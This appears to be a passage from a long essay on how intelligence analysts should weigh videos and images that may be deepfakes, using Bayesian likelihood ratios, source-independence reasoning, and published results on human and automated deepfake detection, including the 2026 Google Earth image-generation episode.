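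Defining authenticity within the existing grades is a smaller change than adding a third character. But the activist's video is the best argument for adding one, because a fake and a genuine recording of the same real event can otherwise receive the same code. A third character would let the commander believe the launchers exist and still know not to use the video as proof.

Graders who now match the number to the letter could easily match the third character too. Finer sub-scales would require more precision from officers who already have trouble choosing among six numbers. Software would grade more consistently, but a fake that fooled it once would fool it every time.

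Authenticating a video from its content can also be circular. Diamantis and colleagues point out that a perfect fake differs from a genuine recording only in that the event never happened. To prove such a video authentic from its content, an analyst would first have to prove that the event happened, which is what he wanted the video for. Unless technical examination exposed a flaw, the third character for most anonymous videos would also be "cannot be judged".

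The third character would be more useful if it described where a recording came from instead of how convincing it looks. It could have four values: the service made the recording with its own sensor and has held it ever since; the service has identified and questioned the person who made it; nobody knows who made it; or someone has shown that it is forged or misdated. Graders would probably agree on these more often than on "fairly authentic", because they are mostly facts about how the recording was handled. The phone video would get the third value, and the commander would know that the next step is to find whoever filmed it.

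### Whether recordings lose a special standing

The philosopher Regina Rini thinks that treating a video like any other claim misses what recordings used to do. As Diamantis and colleagues explain her 2020 argument, we rely on what other people tell us because speakers are supposed to be sincere and competent, and their reputations suffer if they are not. Recordings help enforce this because people are more careful with the truth when they know a camera may catch them out. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop". If deepfakes remove it, she argues, people will have less reason to trust either video or each other's word.

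Her argument applies readily to intelligence. A harbour pilot may earn his A partly because photographs of the berths keep confirming his reports, and an agent who knows satellites can check his stories has a reason not to invent them. If services could no longer trust their photographs, they would have less basis for the grades they give people.

Diamantis and colleagues explain why distrust of video may be reasonable. Many philosophers hold that we may believe what we see unless we have a specific reason for doubt. The possibility that an evil demon is deceiving us is not such a reason, since nothing suggests that the demon exists, but there is plenty of evidence that deepfakes do. Videos can also contradict each other, which ordinary sight seldom does. If another unknown account posted a video of the same road, empty at the same hour, there might be nothing in either clip to show which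 was false.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, another philosopher, is less worried. He notes that people have always manipulated photographs, and says we still trust photographs because professional norms developed that punish manipulation. He expects similar norms for video. Diamantis and colleagues reply that most people who bring videos to court are not professionals, and that nobody can enforce a norm against undetectable fakes. A hostile intelligence service would be even less likely to follow such norms.

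Harris's reply, that viewers can still rely on video from trusted sources, works better for intelligence than for courts. Diamantis and colleagues doubt that it would work at a trial, where the parties have little trust in each other and there are no approved suppliers of video. But an intelligence service has suppliers it can trust, including its own satellites and drones, and their pictures can still expose an agent's lies. The backstop Rini describes is therefore weakest for recordings of unknown origin, such as the phone video.

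In a 2021 paper on deepfakes, Don Fallis offers a way to measure the loss. A video carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it did not, and the greater the difference, the more information it carries. When faking a missile column took a film crew, a video like this one would rarely have appeared unless launchers were on the road. Now anyone with the right software can make one. Fallis argues that this makes genuine videos less informative too, because viewers who cannot tell them from fakes have to allow for the fakes. If a bystander really did film the launchers at dusk, his video is weaker evidence than it would have been twenty years ago.

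## How much a recording should change a belief

Bayes' rule for revising beliefs combines the comparison Fallis makes in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) with how likely the event seemed before the video arrived. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that missile launchers are on the move on a given morning. Over a thousand such mornings, they would be moving on 100 and not moving on 900. Suppose also that the garrison gates stand open on half of the mornings when launchers are moving and on a tenth of the others. The gates would then be open on 50 mornings of the first kind and 90 of the second. A commander who sees open gates should put the odds at 50 to 90, which is a probability of 36%. Open gates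 are five times as likely when the launchers are moving, and his odds have grown fivefold:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper Zlotnick gave in 1970, describes research on this rule that the CIA sponsored while he was an analyst there. Analysts supplied only likelihood ratios, and a computer kept the running odds. If foreign troops moved to a border, an analyst would assume that war was imminent and ask how likely the deployment was, then assume the opposite and ask again. If the deployment seemed twice as likely under the war hypothesis, the analyst entered 2/1. The revised odds then became the starting odds for the next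 report. Zlotnick thought this freed analysts from defending their earlier conclusions, since they judged only the evidence. He also cited psychological research suggesting that people weigh a single item of evidence better than a whole body of it.

### The code as half a calculation

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, treats the two grades of the Admiralty Code as inputs to Bayes' rule. He takes the credibility number as the prior probability, or how likely the event was given everything the service knew beforehand. He takes the reliability letter as the likelihood, or the chance that the source would send this report if the event had happened. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the overall chance of receiving such a report, true or false. The code gives both grades without combining them, so a reader who gets a B4 cannot tell how probable the event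 now is, or whether some rival explanation has become more probable.

The complaint is fair, although neither grade quite fits the part that Tucker gives it.

The letter depends mostly on the share of a source's past reports that proved true, whereas a likelihood is the chance that the source would report something if it were true. Imagine an agent who reports a convoy only after walking up and touching the lorries. He has always been right, which earns him an A, but he misses nine convoys in ten, so the chance that he would report any particular convoy is 10%. His reports are valuable because he almost never reports a convoy that does not exist, which the 10% figure does not reflect. Tucker quotes David Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noted in 2018 that one analyst may treat reliability as the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, while another treats it as the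 probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

The number has a different problem, which Tucker raises. NATO's 2003 standard gave a 1 to information that agreed with existing reports and certainly came from another source. It gave a 2 when earlier reports supported the information well but staff could not guarantee that the sources were independent. Grades 3 to 5 described only how well the information fitted what the service already knew. Confirmation by an independent source is new evidence, so a 1 reflects more than the service's prior beliefs.

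An analyst can count the same evidence twice if a recording's grade already reflects other reports. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the launchers are moving, and the service intercepts a message that is nine times as likely if they are moving as if they are not. The message raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or a probability of 50%. A grader then gives a phone video of the launchers a good credibility number because the intercept supports it. If the analyst treats that number as a prior of 50% and applies the intercept again, he reaches 90% from one message.

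A prior can safely include confirmation, since the revised odds in Zlotnick's tests served as the prior for the next evidence. But the analyst has to know which reports went into the prior, and a grade of 1 alone does not show that.

### The likelihood ratio of a recording

Neither grade gives the likelihood ratio of a recording, so the analyst has to estimate it from the ways the recording could have reached him. The phone video of four launchers on a country road could have reached him in four ways.

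| | Launchers are moving | Launchers are not moving |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine recording** | g: a bystander films them | m: a bystander films something else, and the analyst misreads it |
| **Forged recording** | f1: someone forges a video of a real movement | f0: someone forges a video of a movement that is not happening |

Each letter stands for the chance of receiving such a video in that way. The chance of receiving it if the launchers are moving is the sum of the left column, and the chance of receiving it if they are not is the sum of the right. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

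(g + f1) / (m + f0)

An old video of launchers that someone has deliberately reposted with yesterday's date counts as forged here. If an honest user got the date wrong, the video belongs under m.

Adding the chances is correct only if the two outcomes in each column can't both happen. That is nearly true of a single clip, which is either a bystander's recording or a forgery. (An analyst can class a genuine video with four launchers pasted in as forged.) But if the question is whether any video of launchers will turn up, a bystander and a forger may both post one on the same evening, and adding would count that evening twice.

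### What the numbers do

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The commander starts with a 10% belief that the launchers are moving. If they are, the chance that somebody films them and the video reaches the service is even, so g is 0.5. If they are not, the chance that the service receives a genuine video of something similar, such as bridge sections, and misreads it is one in a hundred, so m is 0.01. A hostile forger has no need to fake a video of a column that exists, so f1 is 0 for now. The remaining number is f0, the chance that someone would forge this video when the launchers are not moving.

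| f0 | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 45 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 74% |
| 0.05 | 8.3 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 21% |

The video is the same in every row, but in the top row it gives the commander good reason to believe the launchers are there, while in the bottom row it gives him only slightly more reason to worry than he had before seeing it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which deals with false discoveries that AI tools produce in science, makes the general point that the strength of evidence depends on the chance of seeing it when the hypothesis is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

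Tucker holds that a report from a single source can never be more probable than the source is reliable. That is wrong if reliability is a likelihood, as he defines it. In the top row, a genuine video had only a 50% chance of arriving, yet belief rises to 83% because the video would hardly ever arrive if the claim were false.

A high f0 also limits how much any single recording can change a belief. Suppose the picture is too sharp to misread and a real column would certainly have produced one like it. Then m is 0 and g is 1, but with f0 at 0.2 the ratio is only 5 and belief rises only to 36%. A better camera would not raise it further. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, argues that because evidence can be fabricated, one overwhelming item is somewhat weaker than ten modest items that would add up to the same weight if all were sound.

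A convincing video can even lower belief. If the road is remote and few people pass with phones, g might be 0.05. With f0 still at 0.2, the ratio is 0.24, and the commander's belief should drop from 10% to under 3%. A deceiver is more likely than a bystander to produce a video there, so the video is evidence that somebody wants him to believe in the launchers.

Activists who generate videos of real movements have the opposite effect. Suppose that when they hear of a real column, they forge a video a fifth of the time, so f1 is 0.2, while f0 is 0.001. Belief that the column is real rises to 88%, although the video has about a one in four chance of being fake.

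### Who would forge this video, and why now

f0 should be the chance that someone would forge a video of these launchers, on this road, this week, and get it to the service. How easily they could make the fake matters, but people never make most of the fakes they could.

Zlotnick offers a way to break such a number down. He noticed that analysts often split a vague hypothesis such as "no invasion" into sharper ones, for example that the big power is only threatening its neighbour, or that it is doing nothing unusual. "The launchers are not moving" splits in the same way. Either nothing is going on, or someone is running a deception to make the commander think they are moving. If there is a 25% chance of such a campaign, and a campaign would include a video like this 80% of the time, f0 is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. On an ordinary day with no crisis, the chance of a campaign might be 1%, and the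 chance that it would choose this road 10%, which makes f0 0.001 even though the same software is available.

Motive and timing therefore matter as much as technology. An analyst can ask who gains if the commander sends his own forces to the border. He can also ask whether a summit, a vote on arms supplies or an ultimatum is due in the next few days, and whether a forger would expect this service to find the clip. A crisis raises the prior probability of a real movement as well as of a forgery, so a tense week can make it more likely that the launchers moved while making the video weaker evidence that they did.

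In *Real Fakes*, Harris reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. He argues that fakes weaken the evidence from a recording only if it is relevantly like them, so deepfakes of politicians making gaffes do not stop anyone from learning things from a friend's video. He compares this to the harmless king snake, whose resemblance to the venomous coral snake may make the markings of snakes less informative, but not those of all animals. Harris admits that he has no precise rule for what counts as relevantly similar. Intelligence analysts have somewhat more to go on than the viewers he discusses, since they usually know what each party to a conflict has forged before.

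*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the overall share of synthetic recordings in circulation to estimate how far a voter should trust a political recording. If 30% of recordings are synthetic and 90% of genuine ones carry a signed record of their origin, an unsigned recording that passes a good detector has a 69% chance of being genuine. The missing record counts against it, because a genuine recording would probably have had one. A missing record would also lower g in the launcher formula, but only if phones in that country usually attach one. The overall share of fakes is a reasonable starting point for a voter who knows nothing else, but it could be badly wrong in either direction for the commander, because popular clips and battlefield clips attract different forgers.

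*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) replies to Fallis that deepfakes may produce more false positives and yet pose a negligible threat to knowledge. The argument draws on models of animal signalling, but the formula also shows when it would be right. If f0 doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the likelihood ratio falls only from 45 to 42, because honest misreading was already the larger risk. The loss of information Fallis describes becomes serious once forgery is a more likely explanation than error.

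### Five videos or one radar

By mid-morning, four more accounts have posted videos of the same column from other angles. An analyst who treats each video as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 2.4 every time. His estimate reaches 60% after three videos and 89% after five, and he thinks he has been cautious because he started with a high f0.

But a forger who has made one clip can make another. Suppose a second bystander would post a video of a real column half the time, and a forger who had posted one video would post a second half the time. The second video is then about equally likely whether or not the launchers are moving, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and belief stays at about 21% however many clips arrive. The first video's ratio of 2.4 already accounted for the possibility of a forger, and further clips are to be expected if there is one.

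*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a paper on how language models combine reports, works out an exact case in which two independent sources each issue three reports that may contain copying errors. If the copies are perfect, three reports from one source count as one. If they are imperfect and split two against one, the three together still count as exactly one report for the majority side. Agreement among imperfect copies does add some evidence, because it helps show what the source originally reported. An ideal reasoner's error rate rose from 13.3% to 17.8% as the dependence between the reports rose from its lowest to its highest level. Likewise, forty blurry reposts of the launcher video can help an analyst reconstruct the original clip, but not decide whether the launchers existed.

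Sources are often only partly dependent, as when two bystanders film the same lorries and talk before they post. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on qualitative research, gives everyday examples such as several observations from one interview, different sources on the same event, and documents that quote each other. It assigns a correlation to each pair of observations, as survey statisticians do with people from the same household. Under the standard survey formula, forty observations with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry the weight of about two independent ones, and adding more barely increases that weight. *Phantom Evidence* describes the same levelling-off for scientific results that share a contaminated source.

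An independent sensor can raise the commander's belief further than any number of extra videos could. Suppose a radar aircraft covers the road, detects columns of this size 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when no column is there. If it reports a column, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18, and the commander's belief rises from 21% to about 83%. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 10 divided by 95, and the belief falls to under 3%.

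This works because the forger's activity does not affect the radar. Statisticians call the two reports *conditionally independent* because, once we know whether the launchers are moving, the video's arrival doesn't change how likely the radar is to report a column. That condition fails if the forger can also send canvas dummies down the road. A radar report of a column might then be 50% likely even with no launchers there, so the ratio would drop from 18 to 1.8 and belief would reach only 32%. Before multiplying the ratios, the analyst has to ask whether one person could have arranged both reports. A forensic detector's verdict on the video can enter the calculation in the same way, with its own ratio.

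### Tracing reports to a common origin

Tucker calls sources independent when no information passes between them. He prefers this to the statisticians' definition because one witness can prompt another to speak without telling him what to say. Investigators use this when several witnesses have sworn each other to secrecy. They persuade one to talk, then tell the others that he has talked but not what he said. If the later accounts match his, that is evidence that they are true, because he prompted them without supplying their content. Bayes' rule can also handle this case, provided the analyst weighs what the witnesses say and gives no weight to the fact that they all came forward.

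Tucker traces each report back through everyone who handled it to find out whether information passed between sources. He treats reliability as the share of information that survives each step, and multiplies these shares along the path. If a source who preserves 90% passes on something from a source who preserved 50%, the report's reliability is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Passing through a trustworthy person cannot make a report more reliable, so a grader is wrong to give a clip from the internet a B because the ally who passed it on is rated B.

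A video file can pass through ten people unchanged, but the caption, the date and the story of who filmed it are hearsay, and each retelling can corrupt them. An analyst may therefore have a perfect copy of a video and almost no reliable information about where it came from.

When the paths of several reports meet at one point, which Tucker calls a bottleneck, the reports amount to a single source. His example is Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*, whose hero invents a network of agents and files reports on their behalf. Small contradictions between accounts suggest separate paths, unless someone has added them to make the accounts look independent. Sources who are hostile to each other are also more likely to be independent.

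When the paths are separate, agreement between poor sources can be extremely strong evidence. In Tucker's example, an analyst wants a seven-digit code. A source who cannot remember it blurts out a guess, which is worthless on its own. A second source, who has had no contact with the first, guesses the same seven digits. The chance of a random match is one in ten million. Neither source believed his own answer, yet the analyst has good reason to think that both were drawing on a real memory. He still has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as both sources guessing a well-known taxi number.

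A match is stronger evidence when the code is more specific. Two people guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question will often agree, and it takes seven before the chance that they all guess yes falls below 1%. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which concerns proof in court, makes the same argument about eyewitnesses. One witness with a strange story that would clear the defendant looks like a liar. If a second, independent witness tells the same story, their combined testimony can carry more weight than the sum of the two taken alone, because two liars would seldom invent the same strange story.

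Detail makes a recording more credible only when a separate source repeats it. A more detailed story is less probable to begin with, because more things have to be true at once, and an AI video generator can add torn tarpaulins and muddy number plates with no extra effort. If two videos of a convoy show the same torn tarpaulin on the third lorry, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but one forger may have made both videos.

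Tucker's procedure separates these possibilities in three steps. The analyst asks whether the reports agree by chance or because of a common origin, then works out how the information travelled from that origin, and finally asks what the origin was. For recordings, the second step is usually the difficult one, because matching clips nearly always have a common origin and the analyst has to tell whether it was a real column of lorries or someone forging the clips on a computer.

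Separate liars can also agree without any contact if they want the same thing. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, relied on Maronite Christian sources who promised that Israeli troops would be welcomed as liberators. Tucker notes that the losing side in a civil war generally wants foreign help and will describe the enemy as weak. Two activists who had never met could each generate a video of launchers near a border in the hope of getting such help. Agreement between reports deserves much more weight when the reports go against their sources' interests.

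### Numbers that nobody can look up

An analyst could, with some work, estimate g by checking how often videos of known convoys on similar roads have surfaced. Estimating f0 is much harder, because forgeries that nobody exposed are missing from every count, and a forger who learns what a service distrusts will change his methods. Estimates also become outdated. Zlotnick observed that evidence about a government's current policy loses value as the weeks pass, because the policy may have changed, and the same is true of an estimate of how eager someone is to deceive.

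Zlotnick's critics objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures, and that people who think in words find it hard to put degrees of belief into numbers. He replied that analysts disagree just as much in prose, but nobody notices, and that people have always quoted betting odds. In one study that Icard cites, officers took "probable" to mean anything from 10% to 99%, which supports Zlotnick's first reply.

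He was more worried about suspect evidence, perhaps the most difficult problem his research turned up. An analyst's judgment of a report's accuracy depends partly on whether he already believes what it describes. In 1962, analysts who thought the Soviet Union would not be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who said they had seen some. With a recording, the same habit would lead a sceptic to set f0 high because he doubts that the launchers are moving. His doubt is already in the prior, so he counts it twice, and no video could change his mind. He can partly guard against this by asking who would forge the clip, and why this week, before discussing whether the launchers are there.

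Zlotnick recommended the method as a cross-check. When the arithmetic and the written judgement disagreed, analysts would review both. He did not claim that the method had outperformed ordinary analysis. Surprise attacks are rare, so a fair test would take many trials to collect a few interesting cases.

Rough figures are enough for that purpose. Tucker points out that precision is unnecessary when the competing probabilities are far apart, and an analyst can check whether they are by trying a range of values. Suppose two officers disagree about the launcher video, one putting f0 at 0.001 and the other at 0.2. From the video alone, their estimates are 83% and 21%, and studying the clip further will not settle the argument. If radar then detects a column, their estimates rise to 99% and 83%, which may be close enough for the commander. How high the figure must be before he acts depends on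 the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the radar finds nothing, their estimates are 35% and 3%, and it is still worth spending an hour on who might have forged the video.

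## What examining a recording can show

The commander puts the chance that the launchers are moving at 21%. While he waits, the service's technical examiners go through the video. They can look for signs that the scene could not have existed, that software made it, or that someone filmed it at another time or place. They won't learn from the file who might want to deceive him, or why.

### What examiners look for

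The date, hour and place in the caption determine the position of the sun, and so the direction and length of every shadow. If the caption gives the time as dusk, lorries on a road should have long shadows that point roughly east. If the shadows point west, the footage was filmed in the morning or is fabricated. Examiners can also check weather records, because lorries don't raise dust on a road where it has rained all afternoon. They also compare the bends in the road, the skyline and the buildings with satellite pictures of the place the caption names.

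These checks work on both AI-generated video and old footage with a false date. They are better at exposing a fake than at proving a recording genuine, because one impossible shadow can discredit a video, but a careful forger can choose a real road and the right weather.

Other evidence is in the file itself. Phones and messaging apps each compress video in their own way, discarding fine detail. If a clip supposedly came straight from a phone but shows signs of repeated compression, it is not the original file. If one patch of a picture has a different compression history from its surroundings, someone may have pasted it in.

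AI generators also leave traces, most of them invisible to the eye. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, describe detectors that look for faint pixel patterns left when a generator builds up and enlarges a picture. Other detectors measure how a scene changes from frame to frame. But ordinary camera faults, such as repeated refocusing, coloured fringes around bright edges, or grain in poor light, can resemble these traces. A genuine phone video shot at dusk may have several of these faults.

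### What an automated detector reports

A typical detector is a program trained on many real and fake recordings. It gives each new recording a score, and a higher score means a closer resemblance to the fakes. The score is not the probability that the recording is fake, because that probability also depends on how many fakes the service receives. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every recording that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

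Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real recording. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. D3 had the highest AUC, 0.69, of the 18 video detectors that Liu and colleagues tested. When they set its threshold so that it flagged only 1% of real videos, it caught 1.3% of the fakes, barely more than random flagging would. WaveRep had a lower AUC, 0.64, but caught 14% of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate.

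The detectors were no safer at their default settings. One labelled every video fake, and another accepted 99.9% of the real videos but caught only 0.4% of the fakes. Either would give the commander a confident but useless answer about the launcher video. The five detectors that explain their verdicts in ordinary sentences mostly labelled fakes as real.

### What intelligence analysts can see

Researchers at Northwestern University and the US National Security Agency tested how well 32 analysts employed by the US government could identify AI-generated images by eye (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). Each analyst judged 40 still images as real or AI-generated, took a 30-minute training session, and then judged 40 more. The images were 47 real photographs and 50 AI-generated pictures, nearly all in pairs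 showing similar scenes. The researchers split the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw the first set before training and the second afterwards, and the other group saw them in reverse order. Analysts could take as long as they liked and spent 27 seconds on a typical image.

Intelligence analysts had a baseline accuracy of 72% across 2,544 judgements, where guessing would score 50%. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger pool the images came from, so the analysts showed no visible advantage.

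The training covered five kinds of flaw: impossible bodies, an artificial style such as waxy skin, objects that could not work, violations of physics such as inconsistent shadows, and details that did not suit the culture or period. It also included real photographs blemished by compression and poor focus, so analysts would not treat every flaw as proof of AI.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute the gain to better recognition of real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points (interval 0.7 to 27.7). The 4-point rise on AI-generated images could have been chance. Earlier courses had mostly taught people to catch more fakes but also led them to reject more genuine pictures, so a course that improves recognition of genuine pictures would be valuable to a service that must not dismiss a real warning.

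The true gain is probably smaller. The 9 points measure how much more one group improved than the other, but both groups took the training, so the figure mainly reflects differences between the groups or between the image sets. The study's coefficients show accuracy rising from 72% to 73% in one group and from 68% to 78% in the other, an average gain of about 5.5 points. Comparing trained with untrained analysts on the same images gives the same result. Calculated this way, accuracy rose by about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-generated ones, which reverses the study's explanation of where the gain came from. A reported gain of 40 points on portraits depends on the same comparison between groups.

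The training seems to have helped. In a separate analysis that averages the two groups, analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. They also became slightly more likely to call images fake, though this may have been chance. Their comments became more specific. Before training, some wrote comments like "something looks off", while a later comment read "doors don't open unto empty space". A second examiner can check the later comment, and a grader can put it in a source descriptor.

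The study used still images of people, with fakes made by 2024 generators, and did not cover video, audio or satellite imagery. Analysts who learned to check fingers and teeth would find little to use in a picture of a distant column of lorries. Nobody retested the analysts weeks later. Half the images were fake, which may be far from the proportion analysts see at work, and each came without the caption, account or history that an analyst would normally have.

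People do worse on newer video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested viewers on real clips of people speaking in public and fakes made with seven recent generators. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the commander's problem because it used clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Its 20 reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of the generated clips, but they also labelled 22.8% of the real ones as generated. They caught only 40.7% of the clips from the generator that fooled them most often.

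In audio, too, people increasingly mistake genuine recordings for fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares listening tests from 2021 and 2026. People's accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, going from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Listeners seem to have become more suspicious of everything they heard. An analyst with the same habit might dismiss a genuine intercepted call and think this was being careful.

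### Detectors outside the laboratory

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is the usual benchmark for detectors. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), its fakes were collected in 2024 from social media, detection platforms and public submissions, rather than made by researchers for the test. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC is left at about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. *VendorBench-100* (2026) found that commercial products were markedly less accurate than their vendors' marketing claimed.

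Tests from 2026 show the same gap for most detectors, with one large exception for still images. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that most existing detectors were right only 46 to 75% of the time on image collections that resemble what circulates online. The paper's new detector scored 95 to 98% on the same collections, although it was trained on the output of a single generator. This advance means that a service should not judge image detectors by the failures of 2024. It is unclear how long such scores will last as new generators appear, since older detectors also had excellent scores on the tests of their day.

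For video, *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that eight leading detectors fell from 99% on a standard laboratory collection to 69% on real-world material, mainly because they had been trained on outdated fakes and on material without the filters, captions and other changes that videos pick up online.

Detectors did worst in studies where researchers made their own fakes with current generators. This method lets researchers control the conditions, but their fakes may not match what forgers post. Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors, and none caught more than 15% of fakes while wrongly flagging only 1% of real videos. Shykula and colleagues found detectors with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.70 on public-speaking clips, although most had scored above 0.78 on an earlier collection. Liang and colleagues tried seven conventional detectors on crisis footage, and these averaged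 close to 0.5. They also tested ten multimodal models without special training. The best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, which was right about 63% of the time when real and fake clips counted equally.

Sharing makes the problem worse because social media platforms compress videos again, which degrades the traces that many detectors need. When Liang and colleagues simulated sharing on social media, the proportion of fakes caught by a group of specially trained detectors fell from 46% to 1.4%. An examiner therefore has good reason to look for the earliest copy of the launcher video before running any software on it.

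Audio detectors do very well on familiar material and unevenly elsewhere. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, the detector was right 94.5% of the time, over 20 percentage points better than the listeners, but the test did not include recordings found in the wild. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that a commercial detector wrongly flagged at most 0.42% of real studio speech. It wrongly flagged between 1.17% and 5.51% of real speech that had been through online platforms, had been resynthesised, or was in Polish. On speech found in the wild, replayed recordings and genuine recordings with fake passages, it missed many fakes unless its users accepted many false alarms. Intercepted phone calls are very different from studio speech, so the studio results may not apply to them.

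### Satellite images and the Google Earth episode

Checking terrain requires reference pictures that the examiner can trust. On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, one of the best-known sources of such pictures. Users could zoom in on a place and describe what they wanted to see there. Matt Korda, who works on nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. His article for the federation, *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), reports that within hours other researchers had generated images of bomb craters, nuclear power plants and waves of refugees.

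NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) quotes the open-source researcher Henk van Ess, who asked for AI satellite images of scenes including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bombed hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he said. NPR's journalists also easily made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire.

Google said that it blocked harmful topics and that every generated image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its Gemini app and Lens search tool could recognise. Korda wrote that researchers had quickly disproved the claim that anyone unsure of an image could check it this way. He also doubted that casual viewers would bother to check. Detecting a perfect watermark would show that AI had made or altered a picture, but its absence would still show little, because another company's generator might not have added one.

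Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, a day after launch, until it had stronger safeguards. In a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth" and said that some users had shared generated images that appeared to break its rules. Van Ess objected that Google was making fakes "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true".

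The reference pictures used to check a recording may themselves have been altered. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest. The repeated trees revealed the edit, and other providers' pictures showed the buildings. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial photograph he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. An examiner who relies on one map provider can therefore reject a genuine video because its buildings are missing from the map. Comparing several providers is a better check, unless they all got their pictures from the same source.

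Researchers have also trained detectors for satellite images, where there are no faces or hands to examine. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 real and AI-generated images and found that repeated textures and abrupt changes of terrain often distinguished the fakes from real images. But the fakes came from two older collections. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, point out that the fakes in such collections have obvious faults, including blur, warped features and website logos.

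The same group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a larger test with more realistic fakes from newer generators and real pictures from six sources (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, *GDD*, 2026). One detector scored 100% on the older collection it had trained on and 48% on the new one. After training on the new collection, four of the five detectors scored between 94% and 99% on familiar kinds of image. The same four scored between 69% and 82% when both the generators and the sources of the real pictures were new to them.

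One detector wrongly flagged 46% of the real pictures from unfamiliar sources as fake, because it had learned what pictures from certain satellites and aircraft look like and treated anything else as suspect. If an ally launched a new satellite, such a program might flag all of its first genuine pictures.

Other software tries to mark the part of a picture that someone has changed, such as a missile launcher added to a photograph. It also works better on pictures like those it was trained on. On a scale where 1 means that it marked exactly the altered pixels, one program scored 0.95 on the collection it was trained on and 0.27 on the Oak Ridge pictures.

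### What a detector result does to the commander's belief

An analyst who knows a detector's two error rates can include its result in the launcher calculation. In a thousand mornings like this one, the launchers are moving on 100, and a bystander's video reaches the service on 50 of those. On the other 900 mornings, the service receives 9 genuine videos of something else and 180 forgeries. So when the service receives a video, the launchers are moving in 50 of 239 cases, or 21%.

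Suppose the detector misses 10% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of real recordings. It passes 45 of the 50 videos of real columns, 8 of the 9 misread ones and 18 of the 180 forgeries. If the launcher video passes, the commander's belief should rise to 45 in 71, or about 63%. If the detector misses half the forgeries, it passes 90 of them, and his belief rises only to about 31%.

| Detector | Belief if the video passes | Belief if the detector flags it |
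|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of fakes, flags 10% of real videos | 63% | 3% |
| Misses 50% of fakes, flags 10% of real videos | 31% | 5% |
| Misses 86% of fakes, flags 1% of real videos | 23% | 2% |

The last row uses WaveRep's results from the test by Liu and colleagues. A pass from a detector like that is almost no evidence that a video is real, but a flag is strong evidence of forgery because the detector so rarely flags a real video.

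The error rates also have to cover the kinds of forgery the service expects. The 180 forgeries include old footage with a false date, and a program that looks for traces of AI will pass most of it because a camera did record it. If half the forgeries are old footage, the better detector passes 9 AI fakes and 81 old clips, and a clean result again raises belief in the recording only to 31%. Shadows and weather may expose the old clips, so examiners still need to check both after running the software.

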